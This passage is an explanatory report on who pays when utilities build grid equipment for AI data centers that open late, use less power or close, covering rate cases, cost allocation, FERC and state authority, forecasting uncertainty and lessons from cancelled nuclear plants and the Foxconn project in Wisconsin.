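# Who Pays for Stranded Data Center Power, and Could Electricity Regulators Oversee AI Computing?

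## How is a data center's electricity paid for?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Data centers have existed for decades, but companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models now want much larger ones. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe 2025), a Harvard study of electricity prices, dates the change to 2023, when developers began work on sites that draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), as much as the city of Cleveland. By the end of 2024, some had started on campuses that draw a gigawatt (1,000 MW). US data centers used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cites projections as high as 12 percent by 2028.

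Serving that demand takes power plants, lines and substations that last for decades. A utility normally raises the money to build them and recovers it slowly through its customers' bills. A data center can open late, use less power than its owner reserved, or close after a few years, when most of the cost is still unrecovered. Regulators then decide how to divide the rest among households, other businesses, the utility's shareholders and the data center's owner. These regulators also know where many of the largest computing sites are and how much power those sites use, which could help governments that want to oversee AI.

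### Who does what

Investor-owned utilities, which are for-profit companies with a legal monopoly on delivering power in their territories, serve almost three-quarters of US retail electricity consumers (Joskow and Schmalensee, *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, 2024). In return for the monopoly, a utility accepts rates that a state utility commission approves under the legal standard of "just and reasonable." Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten. The commission also has to accommodate public demand for service. According to *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026), that obligation depends on the public interest and doesn't require meeting whatever terms AI companies prefer.

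Who owns the power plants depends on the state. In some states, one utility still owns everything from the plants to the wires that reach homes. Roughly half the states restructured their electricity industries from the late 1990s on, and Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) traces that history. In the restructured states, independent generators own plants and compete to sell power, while the utility keeps the wires. Across much of the country, a nonprofit grid operator runs the wholesale market and plans high-voltage transmission. One of these operators, PJM, covers a region stretching from New Jersey to Chicago and south to North Carolina. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the grid operators and regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission.

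### From request to contract

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new site. It first files a request stating the location, size, voltage and date it wants power, according to RMI, an energy research organization. The request goes to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines. Grid operators have traditionally dealt with new generators and left new customers to the utilities, but ESIG, an association of grid engineers, notes that the size of these sites is forcing grid operators and utilities to work more closely together.

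Engineers then add the 500 MW to a computer model of the grid and look for lines that would overload. A further study covers the design and cost of the fixes. In Texas, the *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) from ERCOT, the grid operator, sets this procedure for any site of 75 MW or more. Planners there test the request against the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), among other criteria, and then list the facilities to build or the operating limits to accept.

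Many requests for power never lead to a building, partly because developers submit the same project to several utilities at once. Texas now charges at least $100,000 to study a request and requires developers to prove they control the land and disclose any duplicate requests in the state, according to a summary of state laws by the Idaho National Laboratory (INL, 2025). Dominion Energy, the largest utility in Virginia, signs three contracts with each customer in stages. The first authorizes engineering work, and the customer can ask for it only after securing a site and submitting an engineered plan for it.

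Dominion Energy expects that any data center above 50 MW will most likely need a transmission line extension and a new substation (*Data Center Requests*). In 2024 the company told customers that large connections, which had taken three to four years, could take up to seven (Axios, 2024). The utility therefore commits money years before it sends the first large bill, based on the customer's own forecast of its electricity use.

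### Three kinds of equipment

The 500 MW site needs a substation and a short line to connect it to the existing grid. Because this equipment serves one customer, the utility can charge that customer for it directly. If the developer pays in advance, accountants call the payment a contribution in aid of construction, and other customers normally don't pay for the equipment.

Power also has to reach that substation, and the study may show that lines fifty miles away need strengthening. FERC calls these changes network upgrades. Everyone connected to the grid uses them to some degree, so their cost is hard to divide. Severin Borenstein, in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), grants that "the data center should pay" is a simple rule for a site alone in its part of the grid. But a new substation may help present or future neighbors,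 and using spare room on an existing line has a cost too if other demand will soon need it. Grid operators have therefore usually spread such costs over all users with a standard charge per megawatt-hour. Martin and Peskoe describe a contract, approved by FERC in December 2024, under which the data center pays immediately for the equipment that connects it, while the utility, AES, recovers the cost of upgrades to existing lines from all its transmission customers.

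A utility that owns its generation may build a power plant for the data center and recover the cost from customers over several decades. In a restructured state, an independent generator builds at its own risk, and the utility's customers pay the market price. A new data center can still raise their bills, even if their utility builds nothing, because added demand raises wholesale prices for energy and for capacity (the promise to be available at peak times).

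### The rate case

A utility cannot simply bill for what it spends. It files a rate case, in which the commission fixes the total revenue the company may collect and then divides that total among groups of customers. *Governing the Grid* puts utilities' requests for increases in 2025 at a record $31 billion. The formula for the total, apart from some accounting adjustments, is the one in the state regulators' own manual, NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*:

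revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is what the utility has invested in plant and equipment, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. The allowed return covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $8 billion, financed half by lenders at 5 percent and half by shareholders at 10 percent (commissions currently allow shareholders about 9.7 percent). The blended return is 7.5 percent, or $600 million a year. Fuel, staff and maintenance add $1,200 million, depreciation adds $320 million and taxes add $80 million, for a revenue requirement of $2,200 million. If the utility sells 20 million megawatt-hours (MWh), the average price is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

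Few customers pay exactly the average. The utility's analysts sort each cost by function (generation, transmission, distribution, billing) and then by what drives it: energy used, demand at peak, or the number of customers. Then they assign each pile to customer classes. Suppose $800 million follows energy, $1,200 million follows peak demand and $200 million follows customer numbers, and that households account for half of the peak:

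| Class | Sales (million MWh) | Energy costs ($m) | Demand costs ($m) | Customer costs ($m) | Total ($m) | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 8 | 320 | 600 | 160 | 1,080 | 13.5¢ |
| Commercial | 6 | 240 | 360 | 36 | 636 | 10.6¢ |
| Industrial | 6 | 240 | 240 | 4 | 484 | 8.1¢ |

The gap between households and industry doesn't by itself show a subsidy. A factory takes power at high voltage and needs little of the local network, whose cost falls on many homes that each use little power. But the table also depends on the commission's method of dividing costs. If the commission assigned demand costs by annual energy use instead of by share of the peak, households would pay $120 million less and industry $120 million more, though the physical system would be the same. Each side hires experts to argue for the method that suits it, and courts seldom overturn a commission's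 choice. Martin and Peskoe quote an older authority on the "notorious disagreements" among experts over cost allocation.

They also stress that the evidence comes mostly from the utility's own books. When FERC audited the utility group FirstEnergy, it found that customers were paying for falsely labeled lobbying expenses, which the rate cases had not caught. Commissions can disallow imprudent spending, or plant that is not "used and useful" in serving customers. Yet they often let utilities recover cost overruns, and some let a utility earn a return on a plant still under construction, so customers start paying before the plant runs.

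### Why utilities like to build

In the formula, customers pay for fuel and wages at cost, and the utility's profit comes from the last term. If the invented utility spends $2 billion on new plant and lines, half of it shareholders' money, its profit rises by about $100 million in the first year. Spending the same sum on fuel would earn it nothing extra. Equipment that a customer has paid for in advance stays out of the rate base and normally earns no profit, so a utility has some reason to prefer spreading the cost of a data center's equipment across all its customers.

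The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that letting utilities earn a return on the capital they invest pushes them toward capital-heavy solutions when cheaper ones would do. Economists still dispute how strong this effect is in practice. Investor-owned utilities charge more than publicly owned ones, but economists haven't agreed that overbuilding is the reason. Data centers are a slightly different case because a real customer is asking for the plant, but a utility that earns more by investing more may have little reason to doubt that customer's forecast.

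### When a new customer lowers everyone's rates

Large customers typically pay a small fixed charge, an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour, and a demand charge based on their highest draw in the month, which utilities usually measure over 15 to 60 minutes. A data center that reserves 500 MW, reaches that level at its peak and averages 80 percent of it uses about 3.5 million MWh a year. At 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $20 a month per kilowatt of demand, it owes about $13 million for energy and $10 million for demand each month, or close to $280 million a year. The energy and demand charges depend on the power actually drawn, so a site that reserves 500 MW and draws only 100 MW would owe about a fifth as much, unless its contract sets a minimum bill.

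Whether the other customers gain depends on the cost of serving the site. If the utility has spare plants and lines, the extra cost is mostly fuel and upkeep, say $140 million. The data center then pays $140 million more than it costs to serve. At the next rate case, that surplus goes toward the fixed costs everyone shares, which lowers the others' average price from 11 cents to 10.3 cents.

If the utility has no spare capacity and has to spend that $2 billion, depreciation over a 40-year life adds $50 million a year, and the return adds $150 million in the first year. With fuel and upkeep, serving the site costs $340 million, but the site pays only $280 million. The other customers cover the remaining $60 million, which raises their average price to 11.3 cents.

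Both outcomes occur. North Dakota's rates fell by nearly a cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, which Latham & Watkins, a firm that advises businesses on data center projects, attributes partly to data center demand. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten and Bistline, 2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered retail rates nationally from 2015 to 2024. Those years may be a poor guide to future rates. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that data centers can lower rates where the grid has spare capacity, but points out that many places no longer have any.

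### Cost shift and stranded cost

The $60 million a year in the example is a cost shift, meaning that one group of customers causes a cost and another pays it. The shift happens because the data center's electricity price is too low, even though the plant is heavily used and the data center pays every bill on time.

People who say there is no cost shift may be using a weaker test than their critics. The environmental group NRDC observes in *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* that studies that find no cost shift usually mean only that data centers cover the costs directly traceable to them. NRDC considers that too little and wants data centers to also pay a share of the common grid at least as large as other big customers pay. With spare capacity, a price of 5 cents would bring the utility in the example $175 million against $140 million of direct cost. Other customers would benefit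 slightly, but the data center would still contribute far less to the shared grid than a factory does. Whether that is enough is a question of fairness, which no accounting study will settle.

Stranded cost is the unrecovered cost of equipment built for demand that never came or later disappeared. If the data center closes after five years, customers will have paid off $250 million of the $2 billion, leaving $1,750 million in the rate base. Some of the equipment may still be useful. A plant can sell its output elsewhere, and a strengthened line may help other users, but a substation beside the empty data center probably won't help anybody. If none of the equipment is reused and the commission leaves the whole amount in rates, the other customers will owe about $180 million in the next year, or 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

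The two problems can occur separately. ThinkSet's *Who Pays to Power AI Data Centers?* (2026), from a consulting firm, makes nearly the same distinction, between the risk of building too much and the question of how to allocate costs. It notes that other customers may pay for data center infrastructure even when nobody overbuilds. A stranded cost also doesn't always reach other customers, because the departing company may owe an exit fee or the commission may make shareholders absorb the loss.

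The yearly shortfall and the stranded cost can also add up. In the example, the yearly shortfall shrinks as the plant depreciates, because the return applies to a smaller balance, and it reaches zero after about 16 years. A data center that stays for forty years may well repay other customers, but one that leaves after five will have cost them about $260 million in shortfalls, plus the stranded $1,750 million.

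### Where state power ends and FERC's begins

No single regulator oversees a data center's whole electricity bill. The Federal Power Act puts FERC in charge of rates for interstate transmission and wholesale power, and leaves retail sales, power plants and local distribution to the states. Texas is a partial exception because FERC does not regulate wholesale sales within the state's main grid.

When FERC approves a transmission cost, the state commission must let the utility collect it, but the state decides which customers pay. Martin and Peskoe follow one case through both stages. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing plant retirements and data center growth, mainly in Virginia. Under its FERC-approved method, PJM allocated half the cost by each utility's share of regional demand and half by a computer estimate of who benefits. Virginia's utilities received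 about half of the bill and Maryland's about a tenth. The states then applied their own formulas. Maryland's assign households an average of 66 percent of transmission costs at its investor-owned utilities. The lines may well benefit Maryland households somewhat, for example by improving reliability, but neither stage required anyone to ask how much of the cost the data centers had caused.

FERC addressed part of this on June 18, 2026, in orders to six grid operators. In the California order, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission preliminarily found that the operator's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable. Among other things, the rules lacked a 60- to 90-day deadline for studying large requests and a standard agreement making whoever takes transmission service for a data center responsible for the upgrade costs. FERC also wants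 these costs posted publicly so that state commissions can assign them to the right customers. State regulators had asked for this. In February, the chair of Iowa's utility regulator told a joint meeting that states cannot charge a cost to the party that caused it if they cannot see what caused it.

FERC's orders claimed no new power over the connection of large customers, according to the law firm White & Case, and they do not cover utilities outside the grid operators' regions, according to another firm, Linklaters. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would have created a federal standard under which large users pay the full added cost of the generation, transmission and distribution they require. According to Jones (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*, the Senate failed to advance it on September 30, so state commissions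 still decide how much of these costs households pay.

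## How does a power commitment become stranded, and how likely is that now?

State commissions have to divide a loss only if a data center uses less power than its utility forecast when deciding what to build. Cappers (2026), in *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers*, told Montana legislators that developers can usually add a data center in two to three years, while the grid equipment to supply it can take three to eleven. The project can therefore change or be canceled while the utility is still building.

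### Five routes to a stranded cost

Some power requests are speculative from the start, such as the duplicates that developers file with several utilities. These requests cost little more than a study. A utility loses serious money only if it includes one in its demand forecast and then orders a plant or power line to match. Equipment shortages push utilities to order early. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) reviewed more than two dozen earnings calls in August and found that the three major gas turbine makers had backlogs ranging from 35 to 116 GW. A utility that waits until it is sure of its customer may therefore get its plant years later.

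A more ordinary problem is a real data center that opens late or uses less power than planned. Suppose the 500 MW site in the earlier example, for which the utility spent $2 billion, has a contract with no minimum bill. At its planned use, the site pays $280 million a year and costs the utility $340 million to serve. At half that use, it pays $140 million, but the utility saves only $70 million on fuel and upkeep, so the yearly shortfall grows from $60 million to $130 million. If the site opens a year late and the commission has already put the plant in rates, other customers pay the plant's full $200 million fixed cost for that year, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

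Some data centers may never buy as much power as the utility planned for. According to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), developers facing long waits for the grid are planning their own gas plants. Many intend these as a stopgap, but keeping the plants running after the grid connection arrives may make financial sense. A utility that built enough to supply the whole site would then have partly idle equipment.

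A data center can also reach full size and then close, perhaps because its owner moves the work to a newer site. In the earlier example, $1,750 million remained unrecovered when the owner left after five years. If the owner is solvent, the utility can collect any exit fee in the contract.

A bankrupt owner may pay neither the fee nor the last few bills. Scott Engstrom of GridX, a company that works with utilities, told Utility Dive that credit risk is among the biggest dangers of taking on very large customers. He expects Google, Meta and Amazon to have plenty of money in 10 or 15 years. The risk is greater with "neoclouds," companies that rent out AI chips. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, points to CoreWeave, which gets more than 70 percent of its revenue from Microsoft and Nvidia and owes over $56 billion in data center leases that run for about ten years.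 If either customer stopped paying, CoreWeave might stop paying its landlords, who might then stop paying their utilities.

In the last route, a customer completes its contract and does not renew it. From January 2027, Dominion will require 14-year contracts from data centers and other customers above 25 MW, which can leave without an exit fee when those contracts end. If a $2 billion investment depreciates evenly over 40 years, customers will have repaid $700 million by then, leaving $1.3 billion. With a 30-year life, more than half would still remain. Contracts that start in 2027 expire in 2041, so there is no evidence yet on how many AI companies will renew.

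### Queues several times larger than the grid

Dominion's record peak demand in 2024 was just over 23 GW, and by the end of that year it had data center contracts for more than 40 GW, up 88 percent since July. Peter Kelly-Detwiler, a columnist for the trade publication RTO Insider, compared those figures and reported an even greater imbalance at PPL, a utility in Pennsylvania and Kentucky. Dominion has since reported about 70 GW of requests, and American Electric Power (AEP), which serves parts of eleven states, reports about 190 GW.

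| Utility | Data center and other large requests (GW) | Peak demand (GW) | Requests ÷ peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, end of 2024 | 40 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Dominion, latest | 70 | 24 | 2.9 |
| PPL, early 2025 | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
| AEP, latest | 190 | 37 | 5.1 |

No utility could connect that much in a decade, and none plans to. Even "contracted" capacity covers very different degrees of commitment. S&P Global (2025) put Dominion's contracted capacity at about 47 GW in the autumn of 2025, but that total included both customers with full service agreements and customers who had authorized only the engineering of a substation. In California, PG&E had a 9.6 GW pipeline in late 2025, of which only 1.6 GW had reached final engineering, according to Energy Central's *PG&E avoids 'big bets' as data center demand softens*. AEP's Ohio utility cut its forecast from 30 GW to 13 GW after it began charging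 developers up to $100,000 for a study, though the state's manufacturers' association says 13 GW is still too high.

Most of the requests in the queue will never need power, but that doesn't mean most of the spending will be wasted. When Energy Central's *Utilities grapple with a multibillion question* summarized the debate in October 2025, utilities were planning to invest $1.1 trillion through 2029, and a common estimate of new AI demand was 60 GW by 2030. That is far below the total in the queues but about equal to Italy's peak demand. David Rosner, then FERC's chairman, warned that a small error in such a forecast "can impact billions."

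The people making these forecasts also have money at stake. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation Energy, said that "the load is being overstated." Constellation sells power from plants it already owns, so it gains if others build less. Utilities gain from building more, and *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the factors that complicate attempts to weed out speculative projects.

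### Why AI demand is hard to forecast

A utility can estimate a new steel mill's power demand from other steel mills, but an AI data center's demand is harder to forecast because the AI industry replaces its main equipment far more often. Large cloud companies write off servers over about five or six years, so a 14-year contract spans at least two generations of chips. Ted Kury of the University of Florida points out that computing becomes more capable and more efficient while the utility is still building, and that both changes affect how much electricity a site uses. Their net effect is uncertain. If a new chip does the same work with half the power, the owner may halve its electricity use, or it may install twice as many chips and use as much as before.

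Financing also adds uncertainty because the companies in the industry depend on each other. Daniel Farris, a lawyer who works on data center contracts, told Utility Dive that chip makers invest in neoclouds, which use that backing to secure data centers and then spend the chip makers' money on chips. Woods (2026) argues in an opinion article, *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, that lenders, landlords and chip makers can each have a sound reason to take part even though their assumptions can't all come true. A utility assessing one customer's credit may miss this dependence, since the customer can look healthy until a company two steps away cuts its spending.

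Neighbors can stop a project too. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, told S&P Global in early 2026 that he expected resistance to grow as long as the industry grew. By September, local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment were threatening even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

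Stranded commitments would matter less if utilities could easily find another use for the equipment. After the dot-com crash around 2000, telephone and internet companies left millions of miles of fiber-optic cable unused, and businesses later found uses for it. Arun doubts the same would happen with power equipment. If a gigawatt site fell empty, he told Utility Dive, "we don't really have anything else that could take up that space." The problem is worst for small utilities. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95 percent of its energy sales by 2032, and because its members own it, it has no outside shareholders to absorb part of a loss.

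### Where things stood in late 2026

Shares of independent power producers dropped sharply on November 17, and Constellation lost more than 3.5 percent. Dow Jones' *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) tied the drop to traders waiting for firmer signs of demand from large customers, and named two coming tests of the AI boom: Nvidia's earnings report and Anthropic's stock-market debut. A disappointment in either could make investors more doubtful about developers' plans for new data centers. Lower share prices don't strand power commitments by themselves, but they make raising money more expensive, which hurts a neocloud building on borrowed money far more than it hurts Google.

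On the same day, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned data center capacity, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the midterm elections. The figure measures planned capacity exposed to political change, not expected cancellations or what utilities have spent.

In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) used data firm Cleanview's project tracker to total the planned capacity in each state, grouped by the position of its governor or governor-elect. He found 158.6 GW in nine states whose leaders back a pause or have imposed one, and another 69.2 GW in states where the newly elected governor wants to change tax breaks or other rules. Many of these sites exist only on paper, and if a developer drops a project at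 that stage, it may have cost the utility no more than a study. Thomas considers the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide less exposed, because the pledges are aimed at new building.

Utilities have to start building years before a data center opens. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 20 leading states in 2027 was under construction by November 1. Their model adds another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, and construction on most of that hadn't started. By Cappers's figures, a utility that needs at least three years to build would have had to start by 2025 to serve a site opening in 2028. Some utilities are therefore probably spending money for developers who haven't broken ground. This makes a late opening the most likely of the five routes in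 the next few years, and the pauses and shortages of 2026 make it more likely still.

There is also good evidence that the industry wants more power than it can get. Data centers already buy more than a quarter of the electricity Dominion sells in Virginia, and Saha and Kearney (2026), in *Top US data center-serving utility Dominion tops profit estimates*, attribute the company's strong second quarter partly to growing demand from data centers. Lutz (2026) reports in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that Southern Company, the parent of Georgia Power, had signed contracts with large customers for 17 GW by August. One of those contracts is for a 3.2 GW OpenAI site near Savannah.

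Supply has lagged behind demand. In its capacity auction for 2027–28, PJM bought less capacity than its reliability target for the first time. NERC expects 13 of the 23 areas it assesses to face reliability problems within ten years, in large part because of data centers. BloombergNEF expects data centers' worldwide electricity use to quadruple by 2035, and says grid connection delays are holding up projects in the United States and Europe. If companies are waiting years for power, a utility that loses one customer should be able to offer that customer's connection to the next in line.

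Warnings of a glut have also been premature before. In 2025 the think tank IEEFA pointed out that SoftBank had not signed any financing for the first $100 billion of Stargate, its data center venture with OpenAI and Oracle, and that Microsoft had begun to talk of overbuilding. By August 2026 a Stargate campus stood in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI had its contract in Georgia.

The disagreement is over whether customers would leave one at a time or together. A single departure does little damage when the waiting list is long. But if a company fails because the whole industry is short of money, the next companies in line will be short of money too. Arun argued in Heatmap that a market correction would strand both the data centers and the energy projects they had prompted, and that no other growing industry could replace the lost demand. He thinks the damage could be reduced because gas plants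 take so long to obtain that utilities could cancel many of them before building them. Solar panels and batteries, in his view, would probably still be worth building because they are cheaper. Canceling plants would not help with substations that utilities have already finished.

### Who paid in two earlier episodes

Utilities have badly misjudged demand before. In the early 1970s, US electricity use was growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double every decade, and utilities ordered nuclear plants to match. Growth then slowed, construction costs rose sharply, and utilities cancelled around a hundred reactors. A credit analyst writing in Energy Central's *AI and Data Server Center Development* compares the data center boom to the best-known of these failures, that of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest.

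The consortium started five reactors and finished one. Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay for two of the abandoned reactors whether or not they ever ran. In 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign those contracts. The consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in US history, and the bondholders lost much of their money. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power across the region, had backed the other two abandoned reactors. That backing remained in force, so the households and businesses it served spent decades paying for plants that never produced electricity.

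Private utilities' losses fell on both customers and shareholders. Commissions often let a utility recover its spending on a cancelled plant from customers over several years, but denied it a return on the unrecovered balance. They also refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars spent on plants that did open. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which had put much of its money into the Seabrook reactor, went bankrupt in 1988.

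Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin is closer to the data center case, because the utility built for a single customer. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer promised a $10 billion screen factory in Mount Pleasant, with up to 13,000 jobs. American Transmission Company, which owns much of the state's high-voltage grid, spent roughly $140 million on a substation and lines to serve it. The company recovered the money from utilities, which passed the cost on to the public. By 2021 Foxconn had reduced its plan to $672 million and about 1,450 jobs. Wisconsin cut Foxconn's tax credits to match, but the substation and lines were already built and customers were paying for them.

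Microsoft started buying land in Mount Pleasant in 2023 for a data center campus, which gave the area's grid the large customer it had lacked. That outcome depended on another industry wanting power just as Foxconn pulled back.

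## Who absorbs the loss when a data center leaves early?

The cost of Foxconn's substation ended up in Wisconsin's electricity bills, but other customers are normally the last to absorb such a loss. Their share depends on which parties are liable before them and whether those parties can pay, so a bankruptcy is far more dangerous for customers than a solvent owner's change of plans.

### The order of loss

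The utility first tries to recover the loss from the customer. If the contract sets a minimum bill, the customer must keep paying for a set share of its reserved capacity until the contract expires, or pay an exit fee to end it early. Without such terms, a customer that closes its site owes almost nothing.

If the customer stops paying, the utility collects the collateral, which may be cash or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay the utility on demand). Collateral is the most dependable source of money for covering the loss because the utility can collect it without the customer's agreement. But tying up cash or bank credit for years is expensive, so collateral normally covers only part of what the customer has promised.

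The customer's parent company may have guaranteed the rest. A guarantee can cover the whole contract, and it costs a rich company little because the parent pays nothing unless the subsidiary defaults. But it protects against the loss only if the parent can pay when that happens.

The utility can also find another user for the equipment. This step may come before the exit fee, because some contracts reduce the fee if a new customer takes over the capacity. A replacement can be easy to find when many customers are waiting for power.

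Any remaining loss falls on the utility's shareholders or its other customers, and the state commission decides how to split it. At first the shareholders usually bear all of it, because the utility collects less money and can't raise its basic prices until the next rate case. The utility then asks to add the cost to everyone's bills. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities have no shareholders to absorb the loss first, so it falls on their customers.

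### What each customer would pay

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data center. The equipment has a 30-year life, so it depreciates by $33 million a year. The commission also allows an 8 percent return on the undepreciated balance. The data center covers the full cost for five years and then closes, leaving $833 million undepreciated. The cost in year 6 is $100 million, made up of $33 million in depreciation and $67 million in return, and it falls by about $2.7 million each year after that as the balance shrinks. The utility has one million other customers. Assume for now that nobody else takes over the equipment and that the commission leaves the whole cost in rates.

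If the contract had no minimum bill, the other customers pay everything, starting with $100 each in year 6.

If the contract sets a minimum bill of 85 percent of the yearly cost, and the owner stays solvent and pays it through year 15, the other customers pay only the remaining 15 percent for those ten years. But when the contract ends, $500 million, or $500 per customer, is still undepreciated. Each customer's yearly charge rises from $11 in year 15 to $73 in year 16.

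If the owner of the closed site goes bankrupt instead, and the utility holds collateral worth two years of minimum bills, the utility collects only $168 million. The other customers' charge stays at $15 for two years, then rises to $95 in year 8.

| | Data center or its collateral pays | Each other customer, year 6 | Year 8 | Year 16 | Each other customer, total to year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
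| No minimum bill | $0 | $100 | $95 | $73 | $1,700 |
| 85% minimum bill, honored to year 15 | $748 million | $15 | $14 | $73 | $952 |
| Bankruptcy, two years' collateral | $168 million | $15 | $95 | $73 | $1,532 |

The totals look large partly because they include 25 years of return on the balance, and a dollar due in year 30 is less of a burden than a dollar due now. Discounted at 8 percent to the day the site closed, the totals are $833, $322 and $684.

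Resale affects other customers' losses more than any of the contract terms. If another data center takes over the bankrupt site's capacity from year 8 and pays its full cost, they lose only about $30 each, compared with about $780 each if it takes half the capacity.

### When shareholders pay

So far the commission has left the whole cost in rates, but it can make the shareholders absorb some of it. Commissions use two main tests to decide whether to do this.

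Under the prudence test, a commission asks whether the utility's decision was reasonable, given what its managers knew or could have known at the time. Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985) counted 42 cases between 1974 and 1983 in which a state commission made significant use of the test, compared with nine in the previous thirty years. Their report, *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s*, was written for a research institute that serves the state commissions. The commission presumes that the utility acted prudently unless critics present evidence that raises serious doubt. It must also ignore hindsight, so critics can't show imprudence just by pointing out that demand never came.

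These rules favor the utility in a case like the illustration. Burns and colleagues found that most commissions were reluctant to use the test against decisions to add capacity, and that many saw no imprudence in excess capacity if the utility had used up-to-date forecasting methods. Many also chose not to hold utilities responsible for industry-wide risks, and a collapse in AI demand would be one. A signed customer contract would make the utility's defense even easier. The contract would also be its weak point, since a commission might well call it imprudent to spend $1 billion on behalf of a newly formed subsidiary with no guarantee.

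A utility can also fail the prudence test after construction starts. Several commissions have held that a utility acts imprudently if it keeps building after it should have cancelled the project. A utility that keeps spending while its customer's finances collapse could face the same finding.

Under the "used and useful" test, a commission asks whether equipment is serving customers now, however sound the utility's decision to build it was. *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) concerned two Pennsylvania utilities that had joined a venture in 1967 to build seven reactors. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980. The state commission let Duquesne recover its spending on those four from customers over ten years, but Pennsylvania's highest court overruled the commission under a state law that barred charges for facilities not yet in service. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a law does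 not unconstitutionally take shareholders' property. The ruling cost Duquesne about $35 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

A state can make shareholders absorb the cost of an idle substation even if the utility did nothing wrong, as long as the company's overall return remains adequate. Supporters argue that utilities plan more carefully when their own money is at stake. Opponents reply that utilities give up the chance of unusually high profits in return for a fair opportunity to recover their prudent costs, so penalizing them for bad luck breaks that bargain.

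Making shareholders absorb the loss may also cost customers money. Cudahy (1991), in *Shedding Light on Duquesne*, pointed to a footnote in the ruling suggesting that a commission might offset such losses by allowing a higher return on equity. Customers would then pay a little more every year to avoid paying for failures.

Commissions have seldom refused outright to let utilities recover their losses from customers. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined 21 cancelled nuclear projects, each with losses above $50 million, on which at least one commission had ruled. One or more commissions allowed partial recovery for sixteen of them. At least one state refused any recovery for five, but several of those refusals had little to do with how the commission judged the utility. Ohio's commission allowed partial recovery for two projects until the state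 supreme court ruled that Ohio law did not permit it. Oregon's commissioner refused recovery for two more after voters banned charges for property that wasn't providing service. New York's commission, by contrast, consistently let utilities recover everything.

Partial recovery usually meant repayment without a return on the unpaid balance, most often over ten years. In the illustration with no minimum bill, the other customers would each pay $83 a year for ten years, or $833 in total instead of $1,700. Investors would get their $833 million back without interest, which at an 8 percent discount rate amounts to losing about a third of it.

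Taxpayers also share the loss, because a utility can deduct it from taxable income. For a typical reactor whose cost was recovered over ten years, the Energy Information Administration estimated that investors bore 28 percent of the loss, customers 30 percent and income taxpayers 43 percent. The federal corporate tax rate was 46 percent then and is 21 percent now, so taxpayers would bear less of the loss today, and investors and customers would bear more.

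Those reactors never ran, whereas a data center's substation would be finished and working. When a finished plant closes early, regulators can disallow the unpaid balance or move it into a separate account, called a regulatory asset, which customers then pay off, according to Utility Dive. California's commission has generally let utilities recover the prudent costs of such plants, though often late and with little or no return for shareholders, according to an American Bar Association review. Commissions have been tougher on cost overruns. Under a settlement over California's Diablo Canyon reactors, a staff attorney at the state commission expected Pacific Gas & Electric to recover only about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion it had spent.

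A state commission has less power to protect customers from costs that FERC has approved. FERC let the utilities that cancelled the Tyrone reactor in Wisconsin recover its cost through an interstate wholesale rate. Minnesota and North Dakota at first refused to pass the charge on to customers. After long litigation, North Dakota allowed it, and Minnesota's customers were paying it, subject to refund, while the state supreme court considered the case. The same limit could apply to the cost of high-voltage lines built for a data center.

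Commissions also limit shareholders' losses when the full loss might seriously weaken the utility. In three of the nuclear cases, they allowed some return on the unpaid balance because they feared the company couldn't otherwise afford to keep serving its customers. Shareholders therefore protect customers least when the loss is very large compared with the size of the utility.

### Who signed the contract

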